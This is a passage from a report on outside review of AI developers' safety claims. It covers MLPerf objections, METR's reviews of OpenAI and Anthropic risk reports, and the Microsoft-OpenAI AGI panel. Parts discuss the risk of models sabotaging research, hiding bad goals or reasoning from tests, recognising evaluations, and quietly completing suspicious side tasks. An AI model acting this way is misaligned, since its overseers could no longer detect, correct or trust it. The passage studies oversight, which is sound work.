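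Another reason to expect less deference from an AI company is that it has a financial stake in the decision. The FDA earns nothing from a drug's sales, but a developer deciding whether to release its own product does stand to earn money from it, and following outside advice could cost it a great deal.

### Objections to MLPerf results

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the results, and chip companies use them in their marketing. Since a small change to the software can make a system look faster than its rivals, the companies have good reason to check one another's entries.

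Before results are published, companies that have submitted them can inspect the other entries and file objections, citing the rule they think an entry breaks. They should then discuss the problem with the entry's owner. The schedule sets one deadline for objections and a later one for fixes. If the two companies can't agree, a review committee of submitters decides. An entry that breaks the rules may have to be corrected, moved to a more permissive category or withdrawn.

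Under MLPerf's rules, the committee can also exclude an entry it judges deceptive, or depart from the rules if following them would defeat the aim of fair and useful results. Either step needs the agreement of two-thirds of the submitters, rounded up. With 20 submitters, 14 would have to agree, so seven could block it. This makes it hard for a few companies to act together against a rival, but it also protects a company that has enough allies among the submitters.

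No neutral third party takes part in that vote. The arrangement probably works because the same companies return each round, and a company that objects to everything can expect the same treatment next time. Setting the rules before anyone knows the results also helps.

The committee's decisions do not create precedents, so members who want a decision to apply in future must write it into the rules. This keeps one hurried vote from governing later rounds, but it can seem unfair. One participant complained that the committee had voted on a late entry in one round and might not do so for a different company in the next. He also thought most submitters hadn't known about a one-hour grace period, because it wasn't in the set of rules they were reading.

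MLCommons' main source of power is its trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* let a company that skips the review publish its own score, but require it to disclose that the result is unverified. Something similar could work for AI safety tests without any new law. A developer could say whatever it liked about its model, but it could use a respected evaluator's name only for results that had passed the evaluator's review. This would put little pressure on developers until customers cared about the evaluator's name.

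### From posts and benchmarks to releases

Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, and a chip company can correct a benchmark entry before publication, but an AI release can be impossible to reverse. Drugs are a better comparison in this respect, because the FDA can withdraw a medicine but can't undo the harm to people who have already taken it. That is a large part of why companies need permission before they sell a drug, and why the permission comes from a regulator instead of a voluntary board.

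Meta's example therefore supports binding rulings on the small questions that come up in every evaluation more than it supports binding rulings on release. These questions include whether the developer provided the access it promised, whether a paragraph contains confidential information, and whether a test run broke the scoring rules. Each matters less to the developer than a launch does, and a mistake on one can usually be fixed. Regular rulings would also let both sides see how good the third party is before trusting it with something bigger. Major launches, by contrast, happen only a few times a year for each developer, and any of them could be its most important decision that year.

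MLPerf's procedure is the easiest to adapt to disputes over test scores, but perhaps not with competitors as the judges. They would need to inspect unreleased models, which no developer would want to show them. They might also have less reason to object than MLPerf's competitors do. A chip company loses sales if a rival's inflated speed goes unchallenged, whereas an AI company may prefer to let a rival's weak safety test pass because any stricter standard would apply to its own next model. Independent evaluators would be better placed to object if they had the same access to the evidence.

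Speed is a problem for all of these arrangements except perhaps MLPerf's. The Oversight Board allows itself up to 30 days even in expedited cases, and an Article 21 body normally has 90. SecureBio, by comparison, had four business days to test Astra. Under Meta's cross-check programme, posts that broke the company's rules stayed up for days while staff gave them extra checks, and those were the days when most people saw them. If a company released an AI model during an arbitration, people would likewise be using it before the dispute was settled.

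## Outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims: what happens when the reviewer disagrees

Some AI companies invite outside evaluators to criticise their safety claims in writing. These reviews are advisory, like the votes of an FDA committee. The best-documented series is from METR, which published one review of experiments that OpenAI ran before releasing a model and five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. METR usually described what it had seen, what it objected to and what the company changed, so the series gives some idea of what advisory reviews can achieve.

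### OpenAI's open-weight model

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and train it further. A malicious user could try to add dangerous skills that the original lacks. To estimate that risk before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then checked whether it reached "High" capability under OpenAI's own policy.

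METR and other outside reviewers examined the method. They saw an early draft of the researchers' paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on an older model. OpenAI let them suggest only additional tests or ways to draw out dangerous abilities more fully, and each suggestion had to be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

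METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as high-urgency.

| Subject of the recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 7 | 5 |
| Additional tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

OpenAI said it had incorporated nine. METR's figures add up to eight, probably because METR counted one of the nine as only partly addressed.

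Some of the advice concerned ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. It could have decided gpt-oss's classification because it was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model, o3, hadn't beaten the expert baseline. METR asked for extra checks on the test. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI switched to a corrected version and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on biology procedures in which o3 had planted mistakes, to make sure that a low score didn't just reflect a lack of practice.

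By METR's count, OpenAI left out four of the six suggested tests, more than in any other category. It also turned down the one suggested safeguard, which METR had called low priority. OpenAI told METR why it had declined each suggestion and explained its choices in the model's published documentation. In its account, METR does not object to these refusals, none of which concerned a high-urgency item.

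METR objected to OpenAI's answer on one urgent point. It had asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model is "High", such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it used a "holistic process" based on test results, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR said it still had concerns and hoped OpenAI would open the thresholds to outside scrutiny.

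So OpenAI took much of the advice about how to run its tests, but wouldn't publish the rule that turns test scores into a decision. Like the states in Gent and Shannon's research, it may have wanted to keep control of the decision. If it had published a threshold, any outsider could have announced that OpenAI had crossed it. A more innocent explanation is that a fixed cutoff on the faulty version of ProtocolQA might have put a model in the wrong category, and a company that can weigh all the evidence is better placed to avoid that kind of mistake. But OpenAI could have published its thresholds and still explained why it was departing from them.

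OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it made one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison of the published paper with the earlier draft, because drafts are confidential. METR had used the comparison to show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria, so readers lost some evidence about the one urgent recommendation that the two organisations still disagreed on.

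### Anthropic's sabotage reports

Five days after METR's account of gpt-oss came out, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on whether its own models might sabotage people's work. Bowman and colleagues presented it as practice for obligations that might later arise under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. They concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the models would take harmful actions on their own and so contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by secretly corrupting the data used to train their successors.

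METR spent about ten weeks on its review. It saw the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the company's answers to a checklist of assumptions. To check those answers, METR got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. It had done only one interview when it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The main disagreement was about whether Claude Opus 4 could hide bad motives. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, so staff would probably have seen signs of any hidden goal. METR thought that concealment might not take any complex reasoning, because a model could learn during training not to write certain things down.

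The review's clearest effect came from a question about that training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for warning signs. If training penalises a model for writing down a bad plan, the model may stop writing such plans down but keep following them. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

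METR needed no authority to resolve this disagreement. Anthropic had been wrong about its own training, found the mistake because someone asked, and had no obvious reason to leave it uncorrected. Thibaut and Walker called this kind of dispute a cognitive conflict, and advisory resolution should work best in such cases. A company might not look as hard for a fact that could delay a release.

In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It had two major disagreements with Anthropic. The first was about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, and METR expected the model to recognise many of them as fake.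 METR also thought Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do.

METR was also less convinced by the supporting claims than it had been in October. It had "mostly" agreed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but it was "uncertain" about the comparable claim for Opus 4.6, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Both organisations still rated the overall risk as very low, but more of that rating now depended on arguments that METR didn't fully accept.

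Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR about the report. Some answers led METR to drop or downgrade objections, but another had a mixed effect. Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention, and it did worryingly well. Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

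### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but called the evidence inadequate. The review was largely about a survey answered by 16 Anthropic employees. The company relied mainly on this survey because its tests of its models' ability to work alone had mostly become too easy to be informative.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey in detail. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore couldn't distinguish sixteen people who each put the chance at 45% from sixteen who each put it at 1%, though the difference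 matters greatly for a claim that the risk of a catastrophe is "very low".

Five people initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But only four of the five had changed their answers. The fifth had never answered the question directly, and Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

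METR saw no sign that the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the method would have been one-sided, because it gave employees who had misread the question a chance to correct answers that were too high but not answers that were too low.

METR also objected to the logic of the argument. Anthropic had tried to show that its model couldn't fully automate AI research, but that wouldn't rule out the danger. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could become much faster even with people still choosing the direction.

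METR sent Anthropic a draft in April and published two versions of the review in May. The original covered the report before any corrections. The updated version assumed that Anthropic would make the corrections it had promised, and dropped two objections. Anthropic had promised to disclose the missing answer and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, since leaving it out slightly overstated the result. METR no longer objected to how Anthropic presented its evidence, but it did not change its verdict on the argument.

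METR had also published two versions of its March review, and for October 2025 it gave the number of issues in an earlier draft. The March and May figures below are the sum of the issues METR listed and those it removed.

| Review | Significant issues, before and after revision | Minor issues, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6, then 3 | 17, then 9 |
| March 2026 | 8, then 6 | 15, then 9 |
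| May 2026 | 5, then 4 | 4, then 3 |

The content of the changes is more informative than the totals, which depend on how METR's reviewers decide what counts as one issue and how serious it is. Anthropic could deal with both objections that disappeared in May by editing a few sentences. The objections that remained, such as the crude answer options in May and evaluation awareness in March, would have required a new survey or new experiments. A company that wants to publish soon will fix the wording first. It may do the experiments in time for the next report, but by then it will have released the model.

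### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report was 186 pages long and covered February to July 2026. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its risk rating for misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but was noticeably less confident in that rating than before.

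METR reviewed the two subjects separately and with very different access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all their conclusions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of his long commentaries on AI companies' safety documents, they questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

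Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive internal data for the review of automated research, which was published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

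METR's larger study of Anthropic, released at the same time, explains why. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI systems doing AI research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of the study and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

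This disagreement matters more than the one in May because it concerns how Anthropic classifies its models under its own policy. In February, Anthropic wrote that if it became less confident that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, it would have to make its risk reports more comprehensive. An outside reviewer can judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, but Anthropic sets the threshold and can change it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since February.

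Days after METR's study appeared, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model did not reach the threshold. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company couldn't say this with confidence after METR's estimate. But Anthropic didn't quite overrule its reviewer, because METR's estimate was for a different internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability, and Anthropic had probably finished most of its assessment before METR published. Still, METR's opinion had no visible effect on the first classification that followed it.

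### Judging redactions

Anthropic redacts some passages from its risk reports before publishing them. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so Anthropic has asked METR, which has seen the full text, to comment on the redactions. METR considers how much Anthropic removed, what kind of material it was, and whether the public reasons for removing it are sound. It also considers whether Anthropic reasonably balanced its legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any of the removed material bears on METR's disagreements with the report.

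In October 2025 Anthropic redacted details of how it filters data and trains its models, and of how the models differ. METR agreed that publishing these details could help competitors. Its one concern was the redacted evidence that Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model, because its own opinion depended on it. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given the reviewers an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4. Readers couldn't see the estimate, but they knew that METR had relied on it.

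The March 2026 report had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It also thought that Anthropic should have cited operational security as well as public safety for the fifth, and that the company could have published part of one passage with little downside. These points had little influence on METR's conclusions. But only someone with the full text can check redactions this way, and a company that knows a reviewer will see the redacted text has less reason to mislabel it.

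Checking a report's redactions doesn't reveal what the company never included. The section METR reviewed in May had no specific redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and survey results that Anthropic summarised instead of publishing. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold them. When text is visibly redacted, readers can at least see that something is missing. No reader of the public summary could have found the missing survey answer, which came to light because Anthropic privately described its follow-up conversations to METR.

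Anthropic can also redact METR's own reviews. In March, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. The November redactions were more serious. Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. The terms of that review allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR says it describes all the redactions that were important to its conclusions.

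This is a reasonable compromise if the reader trusts METR, but a reader who doubts METR's judgement can't check the analysis. Those doubts will be greatest where the conclusion matters most. A second reviewer with access to the same material would help, as long as the company didn't choose both reviewers.

### Who can ask for a review

Anthropic appears to have arranged all five of these reviews itself. METR described the March and May reviews as part of a pilot. According to the October 2026 review, Anthropic engaged the reviewers before it announced a new policy on independent evaluators working inside the company.

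The Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as Anthropic's management, can request an external review of the August risk report. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint directors to its board. The Trust had not requested a review when Mowshowitz discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

A request from the Trust would matter mainly because the answer would go to people who can replace some of those Anthropic's managers report to. When METR tells the managers that a survey is weak, they decide what to do about it, and they are also the ones who would lose from a delay. If METR told the Trust the same thing, the opinion would still be advisory, but k, which in the theory section's worked example is what the developer loses by overriding adverse advice, would be higher.

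How much it raised k would depend partly on timing. A request made before a release could affect that release, while one made three months later could only affect the next model. The Trust would also need some say over the questions, because a company can settle a lot in advance by deciding what a reviewer may comment on, as OpenAI did in its rules for the gpt-oss review.

### Why companies respond to advice

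The most obvious reason is publication. Anthropic saw METR's draft before the public did, which gave it time to correct the miscounted answer and a good reason to do so. But a private warning could also let a company keep a criticism from the public. If METR had published only its updated review in May, Anthropic would have fixed the mistake and few readers would have heard of it. METR avoided this by publishing both versions and recommending the original to readers, as it did in its summary of the May review (METR, 2026) and for the March one (METR, 2026). Anthropic still got credit for its corrections, but the original criticism stayed public.

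Anthropic's general right to veto the March and May reviews looks like a serious weakness, but Anthropic also allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, which gave some protection against a veto. If METR had announced a review and then published nothing, people would have assumed the worst, which might have been more damaging than the review itself. This protection depends on METR mentioning the review early and on somebody noticing if it never appears. In both reviews, METR said it wanted future agreements to let the company redact sensitive information but not veto publication.

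Repeated dealings between reviewers and companies have had mixed results. METR raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in October 2025 and again in March 2026. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed, and listed this as a limitation of its argument. METR's persistence may have contributed to that, although other researchers were worried about the same problem.

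METR had also advised Anthropic in October 2025 to avoid putting unnecessary training pressure on its models' written reasoning, and found the company's suggested steps promising. But in a heading in his review of the August 2026 report, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had exposed that reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Either Anthropic hadn't fully followed the advice or something had gone wrong when it tried to. A reviewer who comes back every few months can at least notice this and ask again.

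The prospect of future access influences the reviewer too, but the record doesn't suggest that METR has lost access so far because of its criticism. After calling Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, METR got far more internal data for its November review than it had ever had. But that is only one relationship, and several AI companies were under public pressure that autumn to give evaluators access. A company under less pressure might be quicker to replace a critic.

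### Limits of an invited review

METR based its March and May conclusions partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months without serious trouble. In March, METR said it would have been less confident without that record. Neither Anthropic nor a reviewer could have had this evidence when Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model.

Safe use is also much better evidence about some questions than others. If Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field of research, one of its many users would probably have found out within a few months and told people, so the absence of such reports is quite informative. Safe use is much weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. If a model had a 1% chance of causing one in any given year, twelve weeks would still pass without one about 99.8% of the time, so a quiet twelve weeks would hardly change anyone's estimate. METR relied mostly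 on the stronger kind of evidence, but a company could easily misuse the argument by citing its clean record as evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

A review that comes too late for one release can still affect the next if it is published in time. The October and November 2026 reviews came out about ten and twelve weeks after the report they examined. They covered the models Anthropic had in mid-July, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 before either review came out.

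All five published reviews of Anthropic's reports agreed that the risk was low or very low. Anthropic's risk assessments may have been right, but published reviews could also all agree if companies invited reviewers only when they expected to pass, or used their veto to block a damning review. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed one. Counting published reviews can't show which explanation is right, because the count leaves out any review that was never published. A public list of every review a company had commissioned, with start dates, would show which ones were missing without revealing anything confidential.

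METR labels an objection "critical" only if it is serious enough to make METR significantly disagree with a report's main conclusion. It gave no objection that label in the reviews it published between October 2025 and May 2026. Anthropic has shown that it will correct a survey result and let an outside reviewer call its evidence inadequate, as long as the reviewer agrees that the risk is low. No one outside the company knows how it would respond if a reviewer concluded that the risk was high.

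## The Microsoft and OpenAI panel on artificial general intelligence

METR could tell Anthropic that its evidence was weak, but no contract attached consequences to METR's opinion. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a stronger arrangement, under which a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI) before certain payments and rights ended. AGI is roughly an AI system that matches or beats people at most intellectual work. Six months later the companies rewrote the contract so that little or nothing depended on the panel's decision. It appears that OpenAI didn't declare AGI in those six months and the panel had no claim to verify.

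The dispute was commercial, and the panel's job was to decide whether OpenAI had reached a milestone that would have moved money and intellectual property between the two companies. Neither company asked it to consider whether a model was safe or whether OpenAI should release it. But like many disputes between developers and evaluators, this one was about what an AI system can do, and a great deal of money depended on the answer.

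### From "pre-AGI" technology to $100 billion

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. For years, their contract provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the wording of this clause from 2019 onward in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

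OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That works as a mission statement but is hard to apply in a contract, because it doesn't say how to measure the work or who should measure it. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. Under that definition, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

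A profit figure is less objective than it sounds, because somebody would have to forecast the profits a system is "able to generate". Profit also doesn't measure intelligence. A system that could do most office work might earn very little if three competitors sold the same thing at cost, while a much weaker one might earn a fortune from advertising.

Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out that this gave OpenAI an incentive to declare AGI as early as possible and regain control of its technology, while Microsoft had an incentive to slow the process down. According to a 2025 press report summarised by OODA Loop, Sam Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark.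 Microsoft was already pushing to remove the clause, according to the same report.

### What depended on the panel

The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025, which Microsoft (2025) announced in a few sentences. The full agreement followed on 28 October. Under the terms described in OpenAI's *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (2025), OpenAI would still declare that AGI had been reached, and the panel would then verify the declaration. The panel could therefore reject a claim of AGI, but the announcement mentions no power to make one itself or to open an inquiry at Microsoft's request.

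| Term of the contract | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

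Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO* puts the revenue share at 20%. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was making $2 billion a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). If the share applied to all of that, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $4.8 billion a year. A panel that took an extra year to be convinced would have cost OpenAI at least that much.

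The research methods, the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its models, are harder to value. This category includes models meant only for internal use. The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so a finding of AGI would have ended its access to OpenAI's research just when that research was most useful to copy.

The third row of the table may explain why Microsoft accepted the panel. Before October, a declaration of AGI threatened its access to everything. Afterwards, its licence to models and products ran to 2032 regardless of what the panel found. The companies had settled the most valuable rights before giving outsiders the question, which is close to Gent's advice to governments to lower the stakes of a ruling if they want states to accept one.

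### What the companies kept private

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticizes the companies for not saying who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or even what AGI meant. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella didn't share a definition or a timeline. The October announcement also leaves out who would appoint the experts, what evidence OpenAI would have to show them, how sure they would need to be, and whether the losing side could appeal.

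On 27 February 2026 the companies said in OpenAI's *Joint Statement from OpenAI and Microsoft* (2026) that the contractual definition, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it, had not changed, but they still didn't publish the definition. If it was the $100 billion test, the panel needed people who could forecast profits, and OpenAI would probably have waited a long time for a favourable finding. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI wasn't close to profitability and expected to burn through more than $100 billion by 2029. If the definition was something like the charter's wording, the panel needed people who could test AI systems against human workers, and a finding might have come much sooner.

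It isn't clear whether the panel's finding would have been fully binding. The payments were to last "until the expert panel verifies AGI", which suggests that a finding of AGI would have ended them without Microsoft's further consent. This resembles expert determination, but contracts for expert determination normally say whether the result is final and on what grounds a party can challenge it. The public documents don't show whether this contract did, so Microsoft might have been able to challenge a finding of AGI in court.

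A rejection might not have been final either. Suppose the panel had a 10% chance of verifying a system that fell short, and OpenAI could submit a new model whenever it liked. If the errors were independent, OpenAI would have a 41% chance of at least one mistaken verification in five attempts. A contract that lets an AI developer return to the same evaluator with each new model should limit repeat claims or require better evidence each time.

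### Why they removed the clause

On the day of the February statement, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI and distribute some of OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud service. Microsoft replied publicly that Azure, its cloud service, remained the only one hosting OpenAI's standard interfaces for software developers. Clubic's *Microsoft et OpenAI* reports talk of legal action, but Microsoft never took any, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

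Two months later the companies amended the contract. OpenAI's *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (2026) says that its payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase to mean that, "as far as I can tell", the AGI clause had ended, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says without qualification that no panel remains. They are probably right, but the phrase applies only to the payments. The companies didn't say what happened to the research rights, so the panel could in theory still affect those rights until 2030.

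The companies say they wanted certainty and predictability. Both can budget around fixed dates more easily than around an undated ruling by unnamed experts on a disputed concept, and neither has to pay lawyers and experts to argue over how to define intelligence.

But certainty alone shouldn't have been enough for a deal if the two sides really disagreed about how near AGI was. If OpenAI had expected the panel to verify AGI in two years and Microsoft had expected it to take ten, then at $4.8 billion a year, OpenAI would have expected to pay $9.6 billion under the old terms and Microsoft would have expected to collect $48 billion. Payments through 2030 come to about $22 billion before any cap, which each side would have thought worse than waiting for the panel. In Farber and Katz's analysis of arbitration, optimism on both sides likewise eliminates the range of settlements both would accept.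 Either the two companies' private expectations were closer than their public ones, or at least one of them disliked the risk enough to pay to avoid it, or something else in the deal made up the difference.

Besides capping OpenAI's payments, the deal let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell on Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract. On that account, the companies were mainly settling a dispute over cloud exclusivity, and they dropped the AGI clause because they were already renegotiating the whole contract. Ending exclusivity also removed one of the main terms that AGI was supposed to end.

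OpenAI's plans to go public may have added to the pressure. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, six weeks after the amendment. Removing the clause made the company easier to value, because investors no longer had to consider whether an unpublished test would decide if its largest partner kept or lost a fifth of OpenAI's revenue. Clubic suggests a less flattering motive, that OpenAI wanted to escape an implicit obligation to reveal when it reached AGI and so gain more control over its story before the listing. The timing is consistent with both motives, so it doesn't show which, if either, was behind the change.

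Microsoft had earlier pushed to remove the AGI clause, which suggests that the panel may only have been a compromise. Microsoft couldn't get the clause removed in 2025, so it got a check on OpenAI's power to invoke it, and then removed the clause when OpenAI wanted something else. The evidence is strongest for the cloud dispute as the trigger for the removal, while the wish for fixed dates best explains what the companies replaced the clause with.

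### High stakes, two strong companies and a long partnership

OpenAI had held the decision alone, so moving it to a panel was a gain for Microsoft. OpenAI gave up control even though few questions mattered more to either company, whereas Gent and Shannon found that states keep control of the decisions that matter most to them. But OpenAI was under pressure at the time. It needed Microsoft's approval to restructure its for-profit business, and it stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it didn't finish by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

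By April 2026, OpenAI had gained a rich new backer in Amazon, and Microsoft had an exclusivity clause it could try to enforce. Each could hurt the other and offer something it wanted, so they could negotiate a deal that avoided the question of whether a system was AGI. The panel couldn't have arranged such a deal because it could only decide that question. A nonprofit evaluator has no cloud contract to bargain with, so a developer that regretted agreeing to a similar panel could leave the clause out of its next agreement with the evaluator.

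The case does least to clarify the role of long cooperation. The companies had worked together since 2019, and Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Fortune reports that they still went through nearly a year of tense negotiation over the restructuring, but their history probably helped Altman and Nadella settle the April terms themselves, as they reportedly did. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI also helped, because Microsoft got back roughly 27 cents as a shareholder for every dollar of revenue share it gave up. Two companies that own no part of each other would find such concessions harder.

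The panel ended too soon, and too little about it was public, to show whether a ruling would have worked. It does show that an agreement to use outsiders can disappear before they decide anything if the two parties can rewrite it whenever they both want to. In a commercial contract, that concerns only the parties, but people whom a release might harm would usually want the clause in a safety agreement to survive exactly when both companies find it inconvenient.

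### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI had an earlier arrangement for safety, a joint Deployment Safety Board they set up in 2021 to review powerful models before release. Microsoft described it in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies jointly defined the capability levels that would trigger a review. Their staff then documented the risks and what they had done about them, and could include outside evaluations. By the time of the paper, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

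The board belonged to OpenAI, the developer, and Microsoft, its main commercial partner, so it wasn't a third party. Both companies stood to profit from a release. Each could still have restrained the other, since one might worry about its reputation when the other was in a hurry.

The board's review didn't work in at least one reported case. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker in April 2026 that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022, without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says the users didn't know. Microsoft's claim that the board reviewed GPT-4 could still be true, because the review may have covered the public launch in 2023 but not the test.

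OpenAI's own directors also had trouble finding out what the board had reviewed. Courthouse News reports that Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who removed Altman in November 2023, testified that he had told them three variants of ChatGPT had been through the company's deployment safety board, apparently the same body. Only one had, she said. McCauley was explaining why she had come to distrust Altman, so her account isn't neutral.

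If OpenAI had declared AGI and stopped its payments without going to the expert panel, Microsoft would have noticed the missing money and had a strong reason to sue. A skipped safety review leaves no missing payment for a partner to notice. The company releases its product sooner, its partner may share in the profits, and users have no way to know that a review was required.

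## Agreements with evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company, with a desk in the building, access to internal records and permission to question staff. When Microsoft reportedly skipped a safety review in India without users knowing, an embedded evaluator would have had a better chance of noticing. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. By December their companies had announced six arrangements with five organisations, one of which was publicly arguing with OpenAI about what it could see.

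None of these arrangements, as far as the parties have described them, gives an evaluator power over a release, so evaluators can only advise on safety. But the contracts do bind both sides on access and publication. Much of the argument since September has been about who settles disagreements between an evaluator and a developer over what those terms mean.

### The pledges of September 2026

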